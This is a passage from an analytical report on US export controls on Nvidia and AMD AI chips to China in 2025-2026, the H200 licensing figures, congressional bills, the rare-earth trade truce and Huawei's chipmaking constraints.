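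In August the administration approved the H20 and the MI308 on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. Jeannette Chu, a former senior policy adviser at BIS, asked in Export Compliance Daily (2025) how the administration would make sure that officials still judged licences "objectively, on the basis of facts and merit". The payment did not reduce the risk that the government had cited in April, that the H20 could be used in a supercomputer. Officials had therefore either come to doubt that risk or decided that something else mattered more.

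Chinese demand then disappeared. On 31 July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. By November, Jensen Huang was saying revenue from China had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*.

### The H200 and the 25% fee

In the same month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a general principle for selling chips to China, under which the United States would withhold a chip only while it was among the best. He called Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, "the crown jewel", and said Nvidia could sell it to China once it was "two, three, four down their chip stack", perhaps in 12 to 24 months.

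On 8 December 2025 Trump applied much the same reasoning to the H200, a late model of the generation before Blackwell. He said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The deal also covered AMD's MI325X. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) and 20% more memory bandwidth. Allowing its sale cut the B300's lead in TPP over the best chip China could buy from 23.6 times to about 3.5 times.

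Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead of Chinese chipmakers by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Huang had also lobbied for the change for months (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the aim was to compete with Huawei, offering the H200 makes sense, because Chinese companies had already stopped buying the H20 and only a better chip could win them back.

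The government changed how it would collect its share, making the 25% an import duty. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which had made the 15% arrangement legally awkward. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for inspection, pays the duty there and then sends them on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

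### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review, but only for applicants who meet a list of conditions:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, meets both limits comfortably.
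- Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample there and confirm the chip's specifications. The laboratory can't own a stake in any party to the sale.
- A company's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped of that product to customers in the United States, measured in TPP.
- The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order, and that chip factories won't divert capacity from American customers to fill it.
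- Military, intelligence and weapons users may neither receive the chips nor use them remotely. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

TPP measures only processing power, and the limit on memory bandwidth partly makes up for that. The volume limit caps shipments to China at half of US sales. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s in the United States, it can send at most 500,000 to China.

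The laboratory test is the easiest condition to enforce, but it only establishes that the chip matches the exporter's description. Keeping the chips from the Chinese army depends largely on declarations by the exporter and the Chinese buyer. BIS promises to check these "routinely" without saying how, and the Commerce Department had only a handful of export-control officers abroad. A cloud company that buys the chips must also promise not to give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on them, which would be very hard for an official in Washington to check.

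The looser policy covers only chips going to users in China and Macau. If ByteDance wanted H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting them in China.

### Requested, approved, shipped and bought

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the Commerce Department's licensing data for the H200 and the MI325X. According to Outlook India, he called it the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the 2018 export-control law. The records made it possible to distinguish chips approved for sale from chips China had received, which news reports had often treated as the same.

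| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and AMD asked permission to sell | More than 3,400,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| Companies shipped | None | By May 2026 |
| Companies shipped | "Very few" | By 14 July 2026 |
| ByteDance and Tencent received | 20,000 in total | By mid-August 2026 |
| Chinese customers bought from Nvidia | Perhaps 60,000 to 120,000 | August to October 2026 |

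BIS approved about 26% of the chips requested, across 21 applications, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. It approved all the chips requested by Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 requested by Alibaba, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The requests probably include some of the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS returned the applications for those H200s without a decision.

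Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, lists approvals of 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent and similar numbers for Alibaba and ByteDance. AMD received permission to sell about 75,000 to a Tencent subsidiary, a ByteDance subsidiary and the ride-hailing company DiDi. BIS may have been applying an informal limit of about 75,000 chips from each supplier to each buyer. If so, the total could grow quickly as more companies applied. By November, the *New York Times* had found about two dozen Chinese companies that the Commerce Department had approved to buy H200s or assemble servers with them.

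The most controversial approvals went to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent received permission for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000. Together they were cleared to buy 272,000, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

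Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the licences. By the list in force at the time, the share was 17%. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June. The January rule also has its own definition of a military user and doesn't refer to the Pentagon's list. But BIS already knew from the February version what the Pentagon thought of those companies, so the timing defends the approvals better on legal grounds than on practical ones.

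### How few chips arrived

Officials and Nvidia have both described the deliveries as small, but for different months. The licensing records list the approved orders as "not shipped", and Lau and colleagues confirm that no approved chip had shipped by May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

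Sales picked up a few weeks later. In August the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in revenue from H200 sales to China for the three months to the end of October.

Nvidia didn't publish the number of chips. $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 at $20,000 each, the price Dario Amodei used for chips of the H100's generation, or 60,000 at twice that price. Both estimates could be too high, because Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland describes the $2.4 billion as sales of "less-advanced chips", which may include chips other than the H200. If the estimates are roughly right, Nvidia delivered several times more H200s between August and October than the *Financial Times* had reported in the summer. That would still be only 7 to 14% of the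 chips BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together.

Kessler's word "trivial" was therefore fair in July but would have been misleading by October. On 20 November a Nvidia spokesperson referred to "limited shipments", which also fits the larger figure, at least compared with the approvals. Bessent said the same day that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", but gave no number of chips. By then Nvidia had halted all H200 shipments to China, including those BIS had already approved.

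### Why Beijing held buyers back

Reuters reported that in December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers it hoped to begin deliveries by mid-February, with a first batch of 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock. In February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that as far as he knew Nvidia had sold none, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia δεν έχει πωλήσει ακόμα τα τσιπ N200 στην Κίνα*. American licensing explains part of the delay, since Nvidia says the process took more than half a year. But about ten Chinese companies had American permission by May and still had no chips.

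Chinese officials were deciding how many H200s to let in. Soon after Trump's announcement, China's planning commission and industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they needed and for what. Two people at the meetings told The Information that officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend or chips from its smaller rival Cambricon. By mid-January, David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

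Beijing relented in August and issued import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could bring in only a small part of its American allowance and had to keep the rest outside the mainland. The American rule applied its looser treatment only to chips going to China or Macau. Hong Kong satisfied both governments, because American export rules treat it as part of China and Beijing's import limits do not count it as the mainland. However, Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. H200s stored there therefore count as approved, shipped and bought but add nothing to China's working computing power.

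Beijing's main motive appears to be self-reliance. Chinese policy has long favoured domestic suppliers once they become good enough. Huawei can't become good enough without large customers, and the largest in the country are ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If free to choose, many of their engineers would pick Nvidia, because its hardware is better and their software already runs on it.

American conduct gave Beijing two further reasons to refuse Nvidia's chips. In 2025 the United States cut off H20 sales without warning and restored them three months later, so a company that built its plans around Nvidia's chips could reasonably worry about the next change. The Trump administration had also announced that it wanted to sell the H200 in order to weaken Chinese chipmakers, and Chinese planners had good reason to refuse if they believed it.

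China's refusal was never complete, since officials let 10,000 chips into the mainland for each of two leading companies. This suggests that they knew a shortage would hurt the country's AI developers and tried to ease it without restoring Nvidia's market there.

### The case for selling

The simplest argument for allowing the sales is money. At $20,000 each, the 879,868 approved chips would bring Nvidia and AMD about $17.6 billion, and the US government's 25% would be about $4.4 billion. All 3.4 million chips would be worth $68 billion. Nvidia's actual sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter would bring the government about $600 million, but they were only 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter. The company has grown enormously with almost no Chinese sales, which makes it hard to argue that American leadership in chips depends on selling to China.

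Kessler defended the January rule on different grounds, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This is the familiar argument that sales keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's CUDA platform. Opponents can reply that Chinese developers were already using CUDA on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia, without any H200s in China. This reply has been weaker since BIS restricted those rentals in November 2026.

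The best argument for allowing sales is that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece mostly about the hawks' victory, concedes that the hawks have yet to answer it. Huang repeated the argument to House members on 1 December, but acknowledged that smugglers had diverted some Nvidia chips to China.

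Moolenaar had disputed the facts behind this argument a year earlier. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes a letter in which he noted that Trump had reportedly been swayed by Huawei's progress. Moolenaar wrote that this progress came from a chip whose parts Huawei had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards because it relied on Chinese factories. If he was right, the controls were already limiting Huawei, and the United States didn't need to sell H200s to counter its progress.

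A bigger problem for those who favour sales is that Beijing protects the market for Chinese chips, and an American licence can't change that. If Chinese officials admit Nvidia's chips only in small numbers, and only for companies that also buy Chinese ones, then an H200 sale adds computing power that Huawei couldn't have supplied, without taking a customer from Huawei.

Lifting the controls in 2026 has not so far weakened Beijing's determination. Supporters of chip sales could argue that Beijing became so determined only after years of American bans. That may well be true, and it would count against the original controls, but it doesn't mean that lifting them would reverse the effect.

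### The case against selling

Hawks start from China's shortage of computing power. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the approved chips come to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, counting AMD's comparable chips as equal. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including smuggled and rented chips. Delivering every chip BIS approved would have added about 19% to that total, and delivering every chip the companies requested would have added 74%.

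Trump's supporters point out that the H200 is an old chip, two generations behind Nvidia's new Vera Rubin line according to Business Today. Moolenaar answered that "aggregate computing power – not theoretical per-chip efficiency – will remain the engine of progress". A buyer with enough electricity can make up for weaker chips by installing more of them. At 3.5 H200s to one B300, the approved H200s would do about as much arithmetic as 250,000 B300s, though less efficiently.

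Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January that the sales were a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" the modernisation of China's armed forces, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The January rule forbids military use, so his argument depends on how well BIS can enforce that condition in a country where its inspectors have little freedom to investigate. It also depends on how much computing power the Chinese military needs. Training the largest commercial models takes far more chips than most weapons programmes do, and the military might manage with the chips it already has.

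The deliveries were too small to test either side's prediction. Between 60,000 and 120,000 H200s would be 1.3 to 2.6% of China's estimated computing power even if all of them were running, and many were probably sitting in Hong Kong without a power supply. That is too few to make a visible difference to Chinese models, and too few over too short a time to keep Chinese programmers using CUDA or to deprive Huawei of orders. The hawks had warned about what would happen if sales grew, and BIS had already approved enough sales for deliveries to grow roughly sevenfold or more.

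### Congress tries to fix the policy in law

Congress played a small part in these decisions until late 2026. Export-control law leaves decisions about particular chips to the executive branch, so the administration could ban the H20, allow its sale and then clear the H200 without a vote. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, tried to change that in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American companies before sending them to China.

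Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House support, and in December 2025 negotiators dropped it from the annual defence act. The January rule adopted a weaker version of the bill's idea by requiring exporters to certify that China sales wouldn't delay American orders. But BIS can rewrite its own rule at any time, as it had just done, whereas it couldn't have changed a statute.

The H200 sales already faced broad opposition in the House. On 21 January 2026, six days after the rule took effect, the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance the AI Overwatch Act (Roll Call, 2026). That version would have let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips much as it reviews arms sales, and would have banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The bill gained momentum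 after the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed broke in late October and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

By mid-November, the Senate's version of the defence act contained three chip measures with sponsors from both parties, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on Blackwell-class chips into law and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres. Accounts of the latest text differ on how long the ban would last. Eastland reports at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe the ban in a revised version as permanent. The ban does not cover the H200 in either account. BIS could keep licensing that chip, though Congress would gain more oversight of the licences.

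The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad, either by location or through an inventory check. It targets smuggling more than licensed sales. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are. The announcement weakened the objection, although smugglers can be expected to try to defeat any tracking system once it is profitable to do so.

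The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then direct the administration to impose controls beyond American borders. The targets include ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have stopped such companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one would let them do so with American permission. Of the three measures, the MATCH Act could most directly slow Huawei, which relies on Chinese factories full of imported equipment.

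On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Eastland, and negotiators had made only minimal changes. As of 4 December the final text had not come out, and both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. The measures were likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century.

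Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang. "The race is not simply about market share," he said there, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). If advanced chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify his sales there. Huang had just said that the best chips should go to American companies when Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" to the country. Huang replied that he didn't remember calling it that.

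Trump had not publicly backed the bills, but he had repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. The administration and Congress therefore disagree less about whether China should get the best chips than about who decides. In the next trade negotiation, the president could lift a ban that rests on his own policy as a concession much more easily than one set by statute.

### Denial from both sides

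American policy on Blackwell chips meets the test of denial, because the United States refused to sell them to China throughout these two years even though Nvidia could have earned a great deal from them. Its policy on older chips fails the test. The administration gave up its ban on the H20 within three months and took a payment, then did the same with the H200, which has almost seven times the arithmetic speed. BIS was clearly rationing chips, since it turned down or left undecided about three-quarters of those requested. But it still approved 880,000, which a government would be very unlikely to do if it believed computing power would decide the contest within a few years.

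Sacks and Trump would say that the sales were a way of holding China back, because they would deny Huawei its customers. This strategy is coherent, and strong suppliers have long used it to discourage new competitors. But it belongs to a contest for market share, and it works only if the customers are allowed to buy.

Beijing didn't allow the H200 sales, but denying Nvidia its market did the United States little harm. Nvidia could easily do without the sales, and American laboratories lost nothing they needed to build their models. Chinese developers were hurt more, because they went without chips that the United States was willing to sell them. A government racing to reach AGI first would more likely have taken every H200 it could get while also building up Huawei.

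Beijing also let Chinese companies use better Nvidia chips in Malaysia while it limited the H200 at home. This makes little sense as a response to an urgent shortage of computing power, but it does make sense as protection for the domestic chip industry, because chips rented in Malaysia don't take up space in mainland data centres that Huawei could fill.

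## Rare earths and the trade truce

China did the United States little harm by turning away Nvidia's H200, but it has a stronger hold on minerals, which American factories cannot easily get elsewhere. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks American carmakers' supply chains ran short. NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* cites analysts who say the shortages helped bring Trump to his meeting with Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, that October. Their truce suspended export controls on both sides and has so far survived a new American rule on AI chips.

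### What the minerals are for

Rare earths are 17 metals used mainly in strong permanent magnets for motors. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep a magnet strong at high temperatures, so makers of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need them. Chipmaking machines also use rare-earth magnets to position the silicon precisely.

Gallium, germanium and antimony are not rare earths, although headlines often call them that. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and in radio and radar chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Germanium goes into infrared lenses and optical fibre, and antimony into ammunition and flame retardants. Nvidia's processors are silicon chips, so a shortage of these metals would probably hurt weapons makers well before it limited the supply of AI chips.

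China's leverage comes more from processing than from mining. China mines about 60% of magnet rare earths, but it refines 91% of them and makes 94% of the magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026). A new American mine is of limited use if its ore has to be made into metal in China. The agency estimates that the magnet projects announced outside China would meet well below 20% of demand outside China even in 2035. China also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

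The American military depends on these supplies too. In July 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop waiving its ban on Chinese minerals, except in narrow cases, starting on 1 January 2027. Freedom Bunker reports that by December Pentagon officials were privately telling large contractors they could still get waivers for urgent needs. Suppliers had warned that they couldn't deliver missiles, ammunition and engines using only American and allied materials.

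### The escalation of 2025

China announced its minerals ban on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes the notice's two main clauses. One barred exports of all "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The other barred exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and tightened checks on graphite. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies brought the metals in through third countries. Chinese companies were getting restricted Nvidia chips in much the same way.

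In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export dysprosium, terbium and five other rare earths. The requirement followed Trump's worldwide tariffs, not a chip rule. That July, Washington lifted a new restriction on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports.

On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the Entity List to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed firms. Listed firms' stakes were added together, so a company would be covered if one held 30% of it and another held 20%, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The rule didn't cover companies that listed firms controlled but didn't own. It affected about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025).

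Ten days later China announced its broadest controls yet. The controls added five more rare earths and dozens of refining technologies to the licensing list and covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. A company could have needed Beijing's permission to ship a magnet made in Japan with Chinese terbium to Germany. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* (2025) notes that the commerce ministry had never claimed such authority abroad in its export controls. The United States had used the same technique against Huawei in 2020.

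The October controls also included a 50% ownership rule, which Mayer Brown (2025) describes as a mirror of the American one. The ministry would in principle refuse licences for military uses, and it would decide case by case on licences for advanced chips and AI. If it had enforced these rules strictly, Beijing could have reviewed some of the materials and parts that foreign chip factories use.

The copied ownership rule is good evidence that Beijing was responding to Washington. But ten days is a short time to write controls on dozens of technologies, so officials had probably prepared much of the package in advance. Trump and Xi were also due to meet within weeks, and the controls gave China more to bargain with. Trump then threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

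### What the two sides agreed at Busan

The two governments published no joint text of the agreement of 30 October 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025) found their separate accounts generally consistent. In the main exchange, the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and China agreed to suspend its October controls, each for a year. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, described both suspensions in a single paragraph, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists both. The United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points, and China promised to buy soybeans and end its investigations of American chip companies.

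The US and Chinese accounts differ on how much China gave up. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM's statement contains no such promise, and most of those controls are still in force.

| Measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until | What stayed in force |
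| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | The Entity List itself |
| China's October 2025 controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | The April 2025 licences for seven rare earths |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 | Licences for these metals, and the ban on supplying the US military |

The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it, and the part of China's October controls that applied to foreign products had not yet taken effect. So both countries gave up recent additions and kept their older controls. The American concession still mattered, because unlisted subsidiaries could again buy technology that their parents could not. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) restores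 the rule automatically when the year ends, and does not mention China's concessions or the trade deal.

### The truce in 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the two countries would extend the truce to 10 January 2027. BIS and MOFCOM extended their suspensions within days of each other in early November. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that BIS again gave no substantive reason, but describes the suspension as made in exchange for China's restraint on rare earths.

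The truce faced a harder test on 16 November, when BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen three days later. MOFCOM said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension by two months.

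Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the new end date for China's suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports roughly matched the end of the tariff deal (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The extension was therefore a small concession, and Beijing can withdraw it in January. The day after Beijing announced the extension, Washington published plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

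Beijing also added other kinds of controls during the truce. In April 2026 it gave officials power to investigate foreign companies that discriminate against Chinese suppliers and to act against those that apply foreign export controls to Chinese firms. In June it barred dual-use exports to ten American organisations, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, after the Pentagon listed several Chinese companies as military companies. Analysts called the ban largely symbolic, according to a Reuters report carried by the Ukrainian site Izvestia. In August Beijing tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States. On 30 November it announced that exports of advanced humanoid robots would require licences. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) connects this requirement to American robot restrictions from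 July rather than to the chip rule.

### Did the United States trade away chip controls?

American officials have long said that controls adopted for national security are not negotiable. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 that the American side had taken such controls "off the table", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Neither government's early account of the summit mentioned the controls.

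The Affiliates Rule is hard to reconcile with that position. It was an export control issued under the same law as the chip rules, and the United States had suspended it in exchange for Chinese concessions less than a year earlier. Two days before Greer spoke, Bessent had announced an extension of that deal. The 2025 restriction on chip-design software, which concerned chips directly, is another exception. Greer's statement is more accurate if he meant the ban on the best AI chips. Before Busan, Trump wanted to discuss Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, but nearly all his senior advisers opposed this and he did not raise it, according to Mail.ru's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The ban stayed off the agenda because his advisers persuaded him, so it was less secure than a fixed policy.

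There is no evidence that the H200 decision, which came 39 days after Busan, was part of the deal. No published account of Busan mentions the decision. Beijing also kept most Chinese companies from buying the chip, which it would hardly have done if it had bargained for access to it. Trump's wish for good relations could still have led to both the deal and the decision.

Delays are harder to judge, because a government can hold back a rule without having promised to. BIS added no companies to the Entity List during the first year of the truce, and the first it added afterwards was Megaspeed. Asked why the Commerce Department had not acted against Megaspeed sooner, Trump said that "if you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China", according to Indian Defense News' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Curbs Ahead of Trump's China Visit* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team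 closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for months for the rule on foreign data centres, and that Trump's courtship of Xi slowed the rule down.

On 16 November reporters asked Trump about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing. He replied, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites the remark alongside American press reports that he had put off tougher chip limits. Yet BIS released the data-centre rule the same day, hours before he left. Concern for the summit could evidently delay a control, but it couldn't stop this one once the Nvidia scandal had made inaction politically damaging at home.

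Trump's remarks are strong evidence that diplomacy affected the timing of chip controls, but they don't show that China gave anything in return for the delay. MOFCOM's complaint about broken understandings suggests that Beijing thought it had some assurance against new restrictions, though neither side's account of Busan includes one. The two governments may have had an informal bargain in which China kept minerals flowing for as long as Washington held off, or Trump may simply have wanted a friendly visit.

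### Deterrence or delay

China's minerals gave it enough leverage to win a pause in new American controls, but not enough to get old ones repealed. Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy that owns GZERO Media, argues in *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* that Chinese retaliation in 2025 was effective and that Trump backed down. That fairly describes the tariffs and the Affiliates Rule, but the ban on Blackwell chips stayed in place, as did China's ban on supplying the American military. Those two bans meet the test of denial, because each government kept withholding what the other most wanted for its most important uses. The measures they suspended together look more like trade bargaining.

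This case also includes some of the clearest reciprocity so far. China banned mineral exports to the US one day after a US chip rule, and issued an ownership rule ten days after a US one. But the two countries were matching each other's restrictions, not each other's efforts to build better AI. In the terms of Richardson's equations, each raised the other's "fatigue", the burden of building more, without gaining any capability of its own. Some of the Chinese measures also responded to tariffs and would have made sense in a trade war that didn't involve AI.

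Mineral controls work faster than chip controls. A shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, while a shortage of chips slows an AI laboratory over a year or more, so minerals are the better threat in a negotiation. But using the threat encourages other countries to build refineries, and it would end a truce that also protects Chinese exporters from higher tariffs. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gave a similar reason for Beijing to hold back. She thought China needed to stop a spiral of further American controls, and that Trump was its best hope of doing so.

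So far this mutual dependence has done more to delay controls than to prevent them. The data-centre rule came out despite the risk to the minerals supply, and both governments are using the truce to become less dependent on each other. Sky News Arabia, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in December that Washington accuses Beijing of failing to ease rare-earth supplies as it promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce expires.

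Congress could make the next bargain harder by putting export controls into law, because Trump could not suspend a statute the way he suspended the Affiliates Rule. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment would probably be "a pretty big red line for China".

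## Huawei's chips and China's supply of computing power

The machines that the MATCH Act would restrict largely determine how many AI chips Huawei can make. Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, but relies on other companies to make most of it. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the processors. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the best AI chips need.

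Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments there fell 44% to 678,000. These figures are from the market research firm IDC, as reported in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei has nearly caught up with Nvidia in China in number of chips shipped, but Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia makes for the whole world.

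### Lithography, yield and memory

A chip's speed depends heavily on how many transistors, its tiny switches, fit on the silicon. TSMC prints the smallest ones with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that ASML is not allowed to sell to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, whose light has a wavelength about 14 times as long. SMIC exposes the same layer several times through different masks to print finer lines than these machines can in one step. Each extra exposure takes time and can be slightly misaligned with the previous one. China's own lithography machines are suitable only down to the 28-nanometre generation, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, so SMIC can't replace its foreign machines yet.

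In a 2026 teardown, SemiAnalysis found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, packs transistors as densely as TSMC's N6 process without EUV light, but that this makes N+3 more complex, less efficient and harder to control. Epoch puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly this two-to-one lead until 2030.

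Yield, the share of finished chips that work, is a separate problem. If defects occur at random, the chance that a die (a single piece of silicon) has none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the die's area and D the number of defects per square millimetre. Epoch gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these work, D is about 0.0026, and only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work.

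This arithmetic probably explains why Huawei's Ascend 950 of 2026 has about a third less total processing performance (TPP) than the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025. The 950's two processor dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. At the same defect rate, yield would rise from 18% to 35%, and because more small dies fit on a wafer, each wafer would produce about 3.3 times as many good ones. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an essay from December 2025, took the decline in performance as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

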